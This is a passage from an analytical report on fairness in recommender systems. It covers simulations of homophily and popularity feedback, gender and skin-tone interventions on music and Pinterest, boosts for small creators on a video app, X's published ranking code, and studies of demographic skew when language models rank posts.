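The drop from 48 to 30 percent exaggerates the effect of the random walk. Twelve recommendations were enough to put an account in the top 0.1 percent by recommendations, whereas the top 0.1 percent by likes and comments began at 320 connections, so accounts with ten recommendations are a far more exclusive group than accounts with ten likes. A fair comparison would use the same percentile for both. Martineau puts women at 54 percent of the top 0.1 percent by engagement, but this is probably a mistake, since 54 percent is their share of all users. *Inequality in graph algorithms* (Stoica, 2020)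 reports that men held most of the top positions even before recommendations and that the recommendations made the imbalance worse.

Women were the majority in these data, so the theorem about minorities cannot explain their loss. The researchers attribute it to stronger homophily among men, who were 1.2 times as likely to engage with men's photos as with women's. Women were only 1.1 times as likely to engage with women's photos as with men's. Averaged over an audience that is 54 percent women, these preferences would give men's photos about 3.6 percent more engagement, if both sexes otherwise engaged equally often. In the growth model, that becomes a lead of about 18 percent by the time women's followers have grown a hundredfold.

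The researchers found the difference in homophily even after they accounted for how much people posted. But they did not measure photo quality, and they tested what two standard methods would have recommended, not what Instagram later recommended. *A Unified Seeding Framework* (2020) reports in a separate table of Instagram data that women received 59 percent of both likes and comments. Women can therefore receive most of the engagement overall and still be scarce among the most popular accounts.

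### Viewers' bias and recommender bias

Creators tend to blame moderation and recommendations for such gaps, while platforms point to viewers. Ionescu, Hannák and Pagan (2023), in *The impact of users’ homophily and recommendation biases on social network inequalities*, simulated both kinds of bias on a platform with 1,000 users and 50 creators. A quarter of each belonged to a protected group. Creators' quality scores came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the platform recommended one creator to each user, with a probability proportional to

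(1 + followers) × (1 − l) for protected creators, or 1 + followers for the rest

where l is the bias in recommendation or moderation. Users followed a creator only if they rated her above everyone they already followed. Biased users added 1 to the quality of creators from their own group and subtracted 1 from the others. This is a strong bias. With it, a random creator from the other group beats one from the user's own group only 8 percent of the time instead of 50.

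Biased recommendations produced more inequality than homophily, the tendency of viewers to prefer creators from their own group. Homophily still left protected creators with fewer followers when recommendations were unbiased. But when recommendations were biased, reducing the proportion of homophilic users made the inequality worse. A likely reason is that protected viewers who prefer their own group keep looking until they find its creators, which gives those creators some followers.

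Boosting protected creators could equalize average follower counts between the groups, but some unprotected creators then had a lower chance of reaching the rank their quality deserved. Ionescu and colleagues conclude that platforms should fix biased recommendations before trying to reduce the number of biased users.

That ordering depends on how the simulation measures the two biases. One is a multiplier on exposure and the other is a bonus on quality, so they have no common unit. A larger bonus or a smaller multiplier might change which matters more, although the researchers report similar conclusions at other levels of homophily. In the two-group growth model, a feed that cut B's exposure by 10 percent in every round would have the same effect as viewers following B at a rate of 9 percent instead of 10. Researchers could tell which had happened from a record of impressions, but not from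 follower counts alone.

### Comparing creators before popularity builds up

Jaoua and colleagues looked for a way to stop early luck from becoming permanent. They use the same rule for following but leave out demographic groups and assume that all viewers agree on how the creators rank. An outcome is fair to the third-best creator, for example, if at most two others have as many or more followers.

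The method shows each viewer two creators in the first two rounds, using every possible ordered pair equally often. Order matters because viewers follow the first creator they see, but follow the second only if she is better. With three creators and one viewer for each of the six ordered pairs, the best creator gets four followers, the second-best three and the third two. Follower counts therefore rank the creators correctly before popularity starts to influence recommendations.

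In simulations with 100 creators and 49,500 viewers, every creator had a fair outcome in at least 80 percent of runs with the comparisons. Without them, the worst-placed creators had a fair outcome in only 57 percent of runs under popularity-based recommendations and 58 percent under random ones. The comparisons did not make viewers less satisfied. Random exposure alone doesn't solve the problem because it doesn't balance which rivals a viewer has already seen.

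The benefit depends on starting early. The simulations used the rating history of 100 film-noir titles on MovieLens, a movie-rating site, and started from successively later points in that history. The comparisons helped when the simulation started with less than about 5 percent of the history. At 5.3 percent the methods were about equally fair, and after that the comparisons did worse than popularity-based recommendations, mostly at the expense of the lowest-quality films. Some unfair states in this model could not be repaired. For example, if everyone already follows the best and third-best creators, nobody will ever follow the second-best.

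The method needs far more viewers when their responses are inconsistent. According to the researchers' formula, if viewers respond correctly 90 percent of the time, each ordered pair needs about 22 viewers for a 95 percent chance that the best creator comes out ahead, or about 218,000 viewers for 100 creators. If viewers are right only 60 percent of the time, the method needs almost 15 million. The comparisons would also reflect any prejudice viewers have, so they could keep a group from falling behind because of bad luck at the start, but not because viewers rate its creators lower.

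### Feeds that rank within the follower network

The models discussed so far recommend people, but most feeds rank posts. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues simulated 1,000 users over 30 days under six feed strategies in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (July 2026). All users behaved alike and reacted to posts at random, so differences in reach came from the ranking, the network and chance, not from quality or prejudice.

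| Feed strategy | Creators shown at least once | Gini index across creators |
|---|---|---|
| All posts, newest first | 99.6% | 0.32 |
| All posts, most popular first | 29.2% | 0.85 |
| Posts liked by similar users | 100% | 0.26 |
| Followed accounts favored, newest first | about 100% | 0.37 |
| Followed accounts favored, most popular first | about 100% | 0.73 |
| Weighted mix of several signals | about 100% | slightly above 0.37 |

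When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, luck largely determined who got the most exposure, and having many connections did not help. When it favored followed accounts and ranked them by popularity, nearly everyone got some exposure, but the best-connected creators gained most. For the top 5 percent by connections, the share of users they reached was up to 40 percentage points higher than with a newest-first feed of followed accounts. In simulations with up to 10,000 users, this strategy no longer gave nearly every creator exposure.

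Morini and colleagues studied well-connected creators, not demographic groups, and their simulated network had no homophily. If one ethnic group had fewer connections, the followed-and-popular feed would presumably widen its disadvantage, but they did not test this. Their results do suggest that platforms should check exposure by number of connections as well as overall, because a feed that shows almost every creator to somebody may still give most of its exposure to a few.

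### What platform data support

Researchers have found evidence for several of the models' assumptions on real networks. Jaoua and colleagues report that earlier researchers validated the model of quality-based following against data from Twitter and the streaming site Twitch. Studies of Tumblr and Flickr cited in *Link recommendations* (2022) found that account recommendations favored popular, well-connected users. Homophily appears in the Instagram data and in the follow-back experiments, but nobody has shown it to be as strong on any platform as Ionescu and colleagues assumed.

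Studies have also found gaps among the most visible or best-connected people. Adleyba and Varol cite a 2016 study by Nilizadeh and colleagues, who found that people perceived as women were at a disadvantage among Twitter's most visible users. Avin and colleagues found that women made up 21 percent of authors in a computer-science bibliography but less than 15 percent of those with at least two mentoring links. That network had no recommender, and the researchers note that the same pattern could arise if women leave academia earlier.

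Jaoua and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not tested another assumption, that viewers keep comparing new creators with the best they have found across many sessions. The assumption that exposure is proportional to followers is also untested and is a poor fit for TikTok, where feedback probably depends more on how early viewers react to each video. A direct test would track impressions and follows for creators of known ethnicity from their first post, but none of these studies has such data.

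Real feeds also rank creators differently for different viewers. Suppose the preference is stronger, so that viewers follow 10 percent of the creators they see from their own group and 5 percent of those from the other, and 80 percent of viewers again belong to group A. If everyone sees the same mix, A has about 14,800 followers by the time B has 2,800. If the feed ranks creators separately for each group of viewers, by their popularity within that group, A has only 8,200 when B reaches 2,800, and its lead can never exceed four to one, the ratio of the two audiences. But B then reaches mostly viewers from its own group, much as Faddoul feared from TikTok's look-alike suggestions.

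In practice, personalization relies on past behavior rather than group labels, and its effect on popular creators is uncertain. In Morini and colleagues' simulation, the feed based on similar users spread exposure widely, but they caution that the simulated users had no stable tastes. Earlier research found that the same method can favor popular items when it learns from real, uneven histories.

### When homophily helps a minority

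A minority can gain exposure from homophily if its members favor their own group more than majority members favor theirs. Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of follow suggestions on networks adapted from Tuenti, a former Spanish social network. They varied the groups' sizes and preferences, and in most of the networks the majority favored neither group. A sufficiently homophilic minority gained disproportionate exposure under every recommender they tried, while a minority that preferred the majority lost exposure.

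Two of their starting networks show why. In both, the majority links without regard to group. In the first, a minority of 10 percent sends half of its links to its own members and gets 10 percent of the majority's links. If everyone has the same number of outgoing links, the minority receives 14 percent of all links. In the second, a minority of 30 percent sends only 5 percent of its links to its own members and, under the same assumption, receives 22.5 percent of all links. Follow suggestions then build on these differences.

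Karimi and colleagues found the opposite, that a minority gains when people prefer the other group. In their main model the majority has that preference too, so it favors the minority. Black viewers who prefer Black creators can therefore help those creators overall, as long as other viewers are indifferent to race. Even when a group's average is favorable, most of its creators get little. In Fabbri and colleagues' simulations, suggestions increasingly went to a few stars within each group, whatever the group's level of homophily.

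## Experiments that shift exposure in music, Pinterest and short video

In the simulations, a gap in exposure could outlast the preference that caused it, even when the feed ignored creators' demographic groups. This is the main argument for adjusting exposure deliberately. Researchers have tried such adjustments in simulated music listening, in live tests on Pinterest and on a short-video app in Asia.

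### Women's place in music recommendations

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, first interviewed nine musicians, seven of them men. Most opposed steering listeners toward particular styles, but all nine wanted platforms to promote women's music. They preferred gradual change, and one worried that listeners might otherwise leave.

The researchers then used listening histories from Last.fm, a site that logs what its members play. The larger of their two datasets contains more than a billion plays by 120,000 people. Among the solo artists whose gender they found in MusicBrainz, an open music database, 15,055 were women and 49,690 were men. Women made up 23 percent of these artists, and almost the same share in the smaller dataset. The researchers trained a common collaborative-filtering model on these histories and used it to recommend ten artists to each listener.

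In the larger dataset, women made up 25.4 percent of the recommendations, almost the same as their share of what listeners already played (25.3 percent), so by that measure the model added no disparity. However, the first woman in a list appeared in about eighth place on average, while the first man appeared between first and second. With random recommendations, the first woman appeared in about fourth place.

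Much of the delay before the first woman appears may come from listeners who play hardly any women and whose recommendations reflect that taste, so the delay doesn't prove that the model ranked women low within each list. The first man also came later than in the random lists (an average place of 1.6 instead of 1.3), which suggests that listeners' tastes differ. Suppose a fifth of listeners get long lists that are 70 percent women, everyone else gets long lists that are 14 percent women, and the order within each list is random. Women's overall share is then 25 percent, but the first woman appears at place 6 on average and the first man at 1.6.

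### Moving men down the list

Ferraro, Serra and Bauer tested a simple rule for re-ranking the model's recommendations:

1. The model ranks artists for a listener by predicted interest.
2. The rule adds a fixed number, λ, to the rank of every man and leaves women's ranks unchanged.
3. It sorts the artists by these new numbers and recommends the top ten.
4. The simulation adds plays of all ten artists to the listener's history, retrains the model and starts again.

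Suppose λ is 5 and women hold fourth and ninth place. The men in the first three places move to 6, 7 and 8, and the man in fifth moves to 10. The woman who was fourth now leads the list, and the one who was ninth comes fifth.

After 20 rounds with λ = 7, the gap in rank between the first woman and the first man had largely closed, but women's share of recommendations was only about 2 percentage points above their share of the original listening. Even λ = 20 added little more than 6 points. Less correction was needed in each round because the retrained model began to recommend more women by itself.

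Accuracy fell by an average of 2.2 percent with λ = 5, 4.9 percent with λ = 7 and 15.0 percent with λ = 20. The researchers measured it by how well the top ten recommendations matched plays they had held back from training, with more credit for matches near the top. These figures may overstate the loss of relevance, because the test counts a recommendation as a mistake whenever the listener had not already played the artist, including women the listener would have liked but had never come across. However, the simulation can't show whether listeners would skip songs or cancel subscriptions in response, because its listeners play everything the system recommends.

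Later simulations were less encouraging. In *Strategies for Mitigating Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation*, Bauer and Ferraro (2023) used the smaller dataset and found that just moving the highest-ranked woman to the top of each list cut the same measure of accuracy by 13 percent. The number of correct recommendations in the top ten barely changed, so most of the loss came from their order. Alternating women and men gave women half the places and spread recommendations among more of them, but accuracy fell further. Women's share and position stayed near the level each rule set at the start, and the researchers concluded that none of their strategies broke the loop. A platform might have to keep such a rule in place indefinitely.

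In *It's Not You, It's Me*, Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) compared how ranking rules and listener behavior affect women artists' exposure. They used listening data from 2013 to 2020, in which women were 21.7 percent of artists, and simulated four kinds of listener, including one that was 10 percent more likely to play music by men. The choice of ranking rule affected women's exposure much more than the kind of listener did.

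Moving every man down seven places brought exposure closest to an even split. FA\*IR, an established method that promotes a woman only when the share of women is below a target by a statistically significant margin, had the smallest effect, even smaller than moving one woman to the top. The target here was 50 percent. FA\*IR probably did so little because short lists provide little statistical evidence. At a conventional 5 percent threshold, two women in a top ten are enough to satisfy a 50 percent target.

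The finding that listeners matter less depends on a mild preference and only five rounds of retraining. In the growth model described earlier, a similar preference produced a gap that kept widening as follower counts grew.

### Spotify's figures

It is harder to establish whether real listeners would follow such a change. While working at Spotify, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer analyzed 30 days of the platform's streams from April 2020 for *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* (2020). Women artists received about one in five streams. Women and mixed-gender groups together had a slightly larger share of the streams recommended through Spotify's own playlists (23.6 percent) than of those listeners chose themselves (21.8 percent).

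That total combines playlists made by human editors with playlists made by algorithms, and women's share may differ between the two. *Spotify Listening Patterns by Gender*, a web page whose figures update automatically, reports them separately. It puts women's share at 23.1 percent for listening that users choose themselves, 23.2 percent for editorial playlists and 19.7 percent for Discover Weekly, a personalized playlist. The page is undated, so it can't show whether women's share has changed since 2020.

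Women's representation in music streaming varies greatly by genre and also by career stage. Epps-Darling and colleagues found that 95 percent of rap and hip-hop streams were by men or all-male groups, whereas around 40 percent of pop streams included a woman. A recommender could therefore match a rap fan's taste perfectly and still suggest almost no women. The team also hand-labeled 1,330 artists of differing popularity. Their poster, *Gender representation in music streaming* (2020), reports that women were better represented among beginners than at middle levels, with a slight rise at the top. Re-ranking established artists would do little for women who stop making music before they reach that level.

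Epps-Darling and colleagues found that, in a sample of 200,000 US subscribers from 2018, people whose recommended playlists contained more female artists also chose more female artists themselves. They didn't change anyone's recommendations, and the correlation would exist even if recommendations had no influence, because an algorithm that has learned a listener's taste for female singers will recommend more of them. Ferraro and colleagues nevertheless cite the work as a field study in which raising women's share of the recommendations led listeners to choose more women.

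Listeners may not correct the imbalance on their own. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025) found that Italian listeners mentioned artists' gender but showed limited awareness of gaps in recommendations.

### Skin tone on Pinterest

Pinterest has tested deliberate changes to exposure on real users. People search the site for images, called Pins, often for ideas about clothes or make-up. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company made fashion and beauty results show a wider range of skin tones. A computer-vision model groups images by the skin tone visible in them, in ranges from lighter to darker. Pinterest first used a "round robin", which takes the highest-ranked Pin from each range in turn. This is fast but barely accounts for how much less relevant the next Pin is.

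The company later switched to a determinantal point process, a method that weighs relevance against variety. It builds the list one Pin at a time, each time choosing the Pin with the highest value of

2θ × relevance + log(determinant of S)

Here S is a table of pairwise similarities among the new Pin and the last few chosen Pins, and θ sets how much relevance counts. The determinant is 1 when the Pins have nothing in common and approaches 0 as they become alike, so its logarithm penalizes repetition. For two Pins with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s².

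Suppose the first Pin shows light skin and the system has to choose the second. The figures are invented.

| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to first Pin | Score if θ = 2 | Score if θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 0.85 | 0.8 | 2.38 | 7.48 |
| Dark skin | 0.70 | 0 | 2.80 | 7.00 |

With θ = 2, the system picks the Pin with dark skin. With θ = 5, it picks the Pin with light skin because that Pin is more relevant. The choice switches at a θ of about 3.4.

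Neither method can show a Pin that the system never retrieved as a candidate, so Pinterest also changed retrieval. For example, it kept the best candidates from each skin-tone range in a separate group so that later steps did not discard them. The main live tests ran for three to eleven weeks, with hundreds of thousands to a few million users in each group.

| Test | Change in diversity measure | Effect on users |
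|---|---|---|
| Search: round robin added, 2020 | +250% | Engagement rose |
| Related products: round robin added, 2020 | +270% | No clear change |
| New users' home feed: simpler round robin, 2021 | +650% | No clear change |
| Related products: new method replaced round robin, 2022 | Small fall | Clicks and saves up more than 5%; share of users who bought something up 1.3% |
| Search: wider retrieval added, 2022 | +14% | Engagement rose |

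These results are the best evidence against the claim that increasing variety must reduce relevance. Silva and colleagues infer that the original rankings may have been suboptimal for both, which left room to improve one without hurting the other. A system already close to the best possible trade-off would have less room to do this.

The large percentages are relative increases in the share of requests for which every skin-tone range appears near the top, usually in the first ten Pins that show skin. Pinterest did not publish the starting values, but a share can't exceed 100 percent, so a rise of 250 percent means that at most 29 percent of searches met this standard beforehand. For the new users' feed, it was at most 13 percent. A list also meets the standard if its only Pin with very dark skin is in tenth place, where it would get about 6 percent of the top ten's exposure under the logarithmic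 weights used earlier.

More importantly for creators, the system considers the skin tone shown in an image, not that of the person who posted it. A clothing company with White owners can meet the demand for variety by hiring models with different skin tones, while a Black designer who photographs shirts on hangers gains nothing. The live tests show that Pinterest changed who appeared in its pictures, but the paper reports no results by creator, so it is unclear whose accounts gained exposure. The system was in use on all three parts of the site when the paper appeared in June 2023.

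### Small creators on a short-video app

Two experiments from 2022 measured what happened to creators. *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, analyzes data from a large, unnamed Asian video app. It defines small creators as those with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99 percent of all creators on the app.

The viewer experiment ran for 11 days in December. The app randomly removed half of small creators' videos from the candidate pool for 4.5 million viewers, while another 9.1 million viewers kept the full pool. Viewers with the reduced pool watched 0.33 percent longer, or about 19 seconds a day for someone who watches 95 minutes. The published standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.61 percent, so the effect could be close to zero.

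Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to quality. In a separate sample, 16 percent of views of small creators' videos lasted at least nine-tenths of the video, compared with 36 percent for other creators. Completion is an imperfect measure of quality, since an app with little data on a new creator may show the videos to people who aren't interested in them. Small creators also covered a wider range of topics.

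Among the most active viewers, who accounted for about 42 percent of watch time, watch time fell by about 0.1 percent, and they saw videos from slightly fewer categories. The difference between active and less active viewers is statistically significant, but the fall among active viewers is not, according to a calculation from the published standard errors. The result is therefore only weak evidence that removing small creators drives away an app's most active viewers.

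The creator experiment ran for two weeks in March. The app raised the ranking of videos by 480,048 small creators and left the ranking unchanged for 480,353 others. The boosted creators received 266 percent more exposure and gained 290 percent more new followers. These similar increases suggest that the additional viewers were about as willing to follow as the usual ones. Boosted creators also posted 5.9 percent more videos and replied more often to comments. Like and comment rates did not fall.

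The benefits were very uneven. Around 1 percent of these small creators already had far more views than the rest. They each gained about 80 times as many additional followers as the others and accounted for roughly half of the total gain. Boosting everyone can therefore create a new set of winners, and it might favor one ethnic group if the slightly established creators mostly belong to it.

The experiment also can't show what would happen if the app boosted all small creators. Viewers have limited time, so some of the added exposure must have come from creators outside the boosted group. Hu and colleagues did not measure those creators' losses. They argue that spillovers were minor because the experiments involved less than 1 percent of the app's traffic, but a permanent policy would involve a larger share.

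Giving small creators more exposure may do little for a demographic minority, because nearly everyone on the app is a small creator, including most members of every ethnic majority. Suppose a minority gets 20 percent of small creators' views and 10 percent of large creators' views, and large creators get 80 percent of all views. The minority then gets 12 percent of all views. Raising small creators' share of views from 20 to 30 percent would be a major change for any platform, but it would raise the minority's share only to 13 percent.

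The viewer experiment still helps to judge how much redistributing exposure would reduce watch time. Viewers finished small and large creators' videos at very different rates, yet halving the supply of videos from small creators changed watch time by only a third of a percent. Ethnic groups of creators probably differ less in quality than small and large creators do, so moving a similar amount of exposure between them might reduce watch time even less. This is only a rough guide, because the experiment removed videos, whereas a boost places videos above others that the system expects viewers to prefer. Even a third of a percent of watch time matters commercially to an app with 300 million daily users.

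### Rules that ignore group labels

Some methods spread exposure without data on creators' demographic groups. Do and Usunier add a bonus to the score of items that received little exposure in earlier sessions. In their simulations with music data, this reduced inequality among artists with little loss of relevance, while a method that imposed strict exposure limits made recommendations much worse. Schirmer and colleagues match the popularity of recommended music to each listener's past taste, so that someone who likes obscure music gets more of it. Platforms have a commercial reason to adopt this because they care about listeners' experience, and less popular artists also benefit.

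Another option is to randomize the order. *Towards FairRAG* (2026), which studies the retrieval of documents rather than creators' posts, compares this with a gender quota. The quota fills about half of the list from each gender, taking the best remaining documents. The random method needs no labels. It orders documents by chance, but higher-scoring ones are more likely to appear near the top, and a setting controls how random the order is.

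Randomizing the ranking evens out exposure well when relevance scores are close. In the six-video list used earlier, picking the video for each place at random, with probability proportional to relevance, would raise group B's exposure from 55 percent to about 99 percent of group A's. Randomizing helps much less if viewers' prejudice has pushed the scores far apart.

The same weakness affects rules that give every new creator a trial. Suppose an app shows each new video to 500 people and promotes those with at least 50 likes. If 10 percent of viewers like group A's videos and 9 percent like equally good ones by group B, about 52 percent of group A's videos pass but only 24 percent of group B's. The cutoff turns a one-point difference in like rates into a gap of more than two to one in promotions. Increasing exposure gradually with the number of likes would avoid much of this amplification.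 Fully correcting the gap would require a lower cutoff for group B, and the app would need group labels to apply it.

### Objections to using labels

The first objection to rules that use group labels is that they treat individuals according to their group. Moving every man down seven places penalizes an unknown male singer as much as a famous one, and it helps women who are already stars. This is a serious problem in music, where exposure is highly concentrated. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a Gini index of 0.87 for recommendations from a model by the streaming service Deezer. In the 2024 simulations, women's exposure was concentrated on a smaller fraction of artists than men's was.

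Supporters can reply that leaving the ranking alone isn't neutral if listeners' bias has shaped its scores. That would justify a correction about as large as the bias, but not necessarily an even split. An even split would give women a share of exposure about twice their share of the artists in these datasets. The case for it rests on a goal for society, as some of the interviewed musicians argued, rather than on evidence of bias in the ranking. A platform can also combine a gender rule with a bonus for little-heard artists, so that the rule doesn't mainly help stars. Or it can promote women outside the main ranking, as Spotify does through its EQUAL program.

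Labeling errors send some help to the wrong people. A boost based on the surname-and-location labels in the North Carolina test would miss its target half the time. Labels may also be missing. Epps-Darling and colleagues had gender data for 86 percent of streams, and the music simulations left out bands. The 2024 data included 950 nonbinary artists among 436,789, too few for the researchers to analyze. Utrecht University's *Music recommendation algorithms are unfair to female artists* calls the lack of data beyond women and men a "massive obstacle". Asking creators how they identify would reduce these errors but would leave out those who prefer not to answer.

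Self-reported labels give people a reason to lie. Women on LinkedIn changed their profile gender when they thought it would increase their reach, and men could do the same on a platform that boosted women. If newcomers get trials, people can open new accounts or upload old videos again to get another one. Platforms could limit trials to one per verified person and check for duplicates, though this would reduce privacy somewhat. People can manipulate ordinary recommenders too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* studies how people can act together to boost a song that the algorithm rarely recommends. On Pinterest, the easiest way to exploit the rule is to photograph clothes on models with different skin tones, which is what the company wants.

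Using demographic labels also carries legal risk. A creator who lost exposure because a platform boosted another racial group could try to sue under the kinds of civil rights law that the plaintiffs in *Newman v. Google* used. Trials open to every newcomer carry less of this risk because they don't classify anyone by race or gender. Platforms that use labels can cite Judge Chhabria's footnote on considering users' characteristics and Meta's settlement over housing ads, but neither establishes that a platform may raise one ethnic group's posts in an ordinary feed. The footnote concerned YouTube's contract, and housing ads fall under their own anti-discrimination law.

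## Language models as feed rankers

A feed can learn from viewers' behavior to favor one group's posts, even without group labels. When a large language model does the ranking, it can also bring in preferences from its own training.

An engagement-based ranker may use a post's text, but it learns what to promote from records of likes, replies and viewing time. A language model can instead take a batch of posts and an instruction, such as to recommend the most informative ones, and rank the posts based on their text. Its ranking depends on what it learned in training about what makes a post informative.

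Ranking with a language model could help some creators, because a newcomer's post can rank highly before anyone has clicked on it and viewers' past prejudice doesn't feed directly into the score. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed treats outrage as interest, and a model that follows instructions might avoid that mistake. But a model's judgment that a post is informative is harder to check than a prediction that 5 percent of viewers will like it. Platforms can count likes, but they don't routinely record whether a post was informative, so an outcome test like LinkedIn's would have no outcome to compare.

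### Platforms that use language models

In October 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, announced that the language model Grok would take over the platform's ranking and process more than 100 million posts a day. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November Grok was ranking both the For You feed and the feed of followed accounts. Bluesky has launched Attie, which uses Anthropic's model Claude to build a feed from a user's description of what they want to see. Instagram uses AI to summarize a user's apparent interests, and the user can edit the summary to change which short videos are recommended, but the AI doesn't necessarily evaluate the videos themselves.

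X still ranks its feed by predicted engagement after moving to Grok. According to X's documentation for its May 2026 code, the main ranker is a model adapted from the published architecture of Grok, a language model.

A separate service called Grox classifies posts by category and checks them for spam and rule violations. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026, X's Grok spam check was also labeling posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies to such a post don't count toward its rank. Mick could not confirm that this rule was active because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is active, a model's judgment directly affects a post's exposure.

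### What X's August code release lets users check

On August 13, 2026, X published much more of the code behind the For You feed, including its filters and the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, X multiplies the predicted probability of a like by 0.5, a reply by 5 and a copied link by 20, then adds up about sixty such terms.

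Other published rules affect creators who depend on strangers for their views. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow its author. Such posts also face 26 visibility checks that don't apply to posts from followed accounts. Some of these checks use spam filters that allow more false alarms in order to catch more spam. Suppose one of these filters wrongly flags a post by each of two creators, one who normally gets 80 percent of her views from followers and one who gets 20 percent. The first could lose up to 20 percent of her views and the second up to 80 percent. So even if the error rate is the same for two groups, the group with fewer followers can lose more exposure.

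Another rule helps small creators by letting X lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around position 15 or 16 in a feed. Mick reports that by December this trial covered accounts with up to 50,000 followers but showed their posts only to people who read the post's language. This spares viewers posts they can't read but gives creators in less common languages a smaller trial audience.

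X is also testing a downloadable file that shows users whether it has put visibility labels on their account or posts. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, the file covers the past calendar month and is for people who have posted at least ten times in the past month. Social Media Today adds that the test involves a random group of accounts at least a year old. A creator who suspects a shadowban can check the file for a label instead of guessing from view counts. However, a post without a label can still rank low because the model predicts little engagement. To compare ethnic groups, researchers would need many creators to share their files and state their ethnicity.

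Outsiders still can't inspect the models X runs. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists Grox's prompts and the main ranker's trained values among the omissions. X has published a small trained model that anyone can run, but its scores may differ from the live system's. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the January 2026 version "redacted" and said it didn't allow real auditing. The August release addresses part of this criticism, but any learned preference for a dialect or topic would be in the parts X has kept private.

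In July 2026, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that X's live system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That check would not establish whether the system gives demographic groups equal exposure.

### The April 2026 experiment

Pagan, Barrie and colleagues tested how GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash rank posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit when the models see only the text. In each trial, a model received 100 posts and picked ten. Five of the six prompts were requests for posts that would interest a general audience, go viral, draw engagement, inform people or generate debate. The sixth was simply an instruction to rank the posts.

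The experiment ran 100 trials for each of the 54 combinations of model, platform and prompt, producing 5,400 rankings and 54,000 picks. The paper's figure of 540,000 "selections" is actually the number of posts the models were shown, counting repeats.

The models tended to select polarizing posts and news, and to leave out posts about daily life. The selected posts also used slightly longer words, which the researchers interpret as a preference for formal or technical vocabulary. They measured each effect with R², the share of the variation in the models' choices that a characteristic explains.

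| Characteristic | R² |
|---|---|
| Polarization of the post | 0.055 |
| Main topic | 0.023 |
| Toxicity | 0.017 |
| Author's political leaning | 0.013 |
| Author's minority status | 0.003 |
| Author's gender | 0.002 |

The figures for authors cover only Twitter/X. Left-leaning authors made up 17.9 percent of the pool and about 27 percent of the picks, while right-leaning authors made up 43.4 percent of the pool and about 39 percent of the picks. Right-leaning authors were therefore still the larger group, although the paper says the picks invert the platform's political makeup. Women wrote a smaller share of Claude's picks than of the pool, and a slightly larger share of the other two models' picks.

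A low R² does not rule out a large loss for a small group. If a group wrote 5 percent of the posts and lost half its exposure, R² would be only about 0.0015. The R² of 0.003 for minority status isn't evidence of such a loss, because minority authors' share of the picks stayed within one percentage point of their share of the pool under every prompt. The main shift was from authors labeled non-minority to authors whose status was unknown.

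The researchers inferred demographics by giving each author's profile and posts to two other language models, and kept a label only when both agreed. This left minority status unknown for 48.4 percent of the 279 authors, which is too many for the result to show much about ethnicity. Only 5 percent, about 14 people, were labeled "minority", and that label combined every ethnic minority in the United States.

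### How a hidden author can lose exposure

Topic, tone and formal wording can act as proxies for an author's demographic group even when a model has no other information about the author. Suppose groups A and B each write 50 of 100 posts, and a model fills ten places with six formal news posts, two informal news posts and two posts about daily life, choosing at random within each type.

| Type of post | By group A | By group B | Places | A's expected places | B's expected places |
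|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, formal | 15 | 5 | 6 | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| News, informal | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Daily life | 25 | 35 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| All | 50 | 50 | 10 | 6.33 | 3.67 |

Group B gets 58 percent of group A's exposure, although the model treats both groups identically within each type of post. An analyst who recorded topic but not formality would find that the model picked 22 percent of A's news posts and 17 percent of B's, which could look as if the model were responding to who wrote the posts. An analyst who recorded both would find no difference within any type.

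Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the feed. Preferring news is reasonable if viewers asked for it. It is harder to defend giving a clear, informal explanation less exposure than an equally accurate formal one. The same mechanism could reward the masculine wording that some women tried on LinkedIn, but the April study did not test that.

### A test with authors who stated their demographics

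Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, used 10,000 Twitter/X posts by 1,000 people who had answered a YouGov survey. The respondents had stated their gender, age, race, education, income, marital status, religiosity, ideology and party, so the researchers did not have to guess these traits. The models and prompts were the same as in April, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the older version.

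The researchers also varied what the models saw alongside the text, such as follower counts, likes and finally the demographics of each post's author. Every model ranked the same 100 sets of posts under every condition, so differences between conditions are not due to different posts. The table shows results from text alone, averaged across the models except where it gives a range.

| Group | Share of authors | Share of picked posts minus share of posts passed over |
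|---|---|---|
| Black authors | 8.6% | −1.6 to −2.7 points, depending on the model |
| Aged 65 and over | 18.0% | +3.5 points |
| Aged 25–34 | 15.7% | −2.7 points |
| Politically left | 20.4% | +3.8 points |
| Politically center | 31.3% | −4.9 points |
| Men, prompt for viral posts | 45.9% | −0.8 points |
| Men, prompt for debate | 45.9% | +11.5 points |

If Black authors wrote 8.6 percent of the posts, these gaps mean they got 17 to 28 percent less than their proportionate share of the picks. R² is about 0.0005 for a gap in the middle of that range, so a substantial loss again looks negligible by this measure.

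The gender gap depended heavily on the prompt. The debate prompt asked for posts that are thought-provoking or would start a discussion, a goal a platform could easily adopt. Under that prompt, men would have received about 56 percent of the places, and a woman's post was about a third less likely to be picked than a man's.

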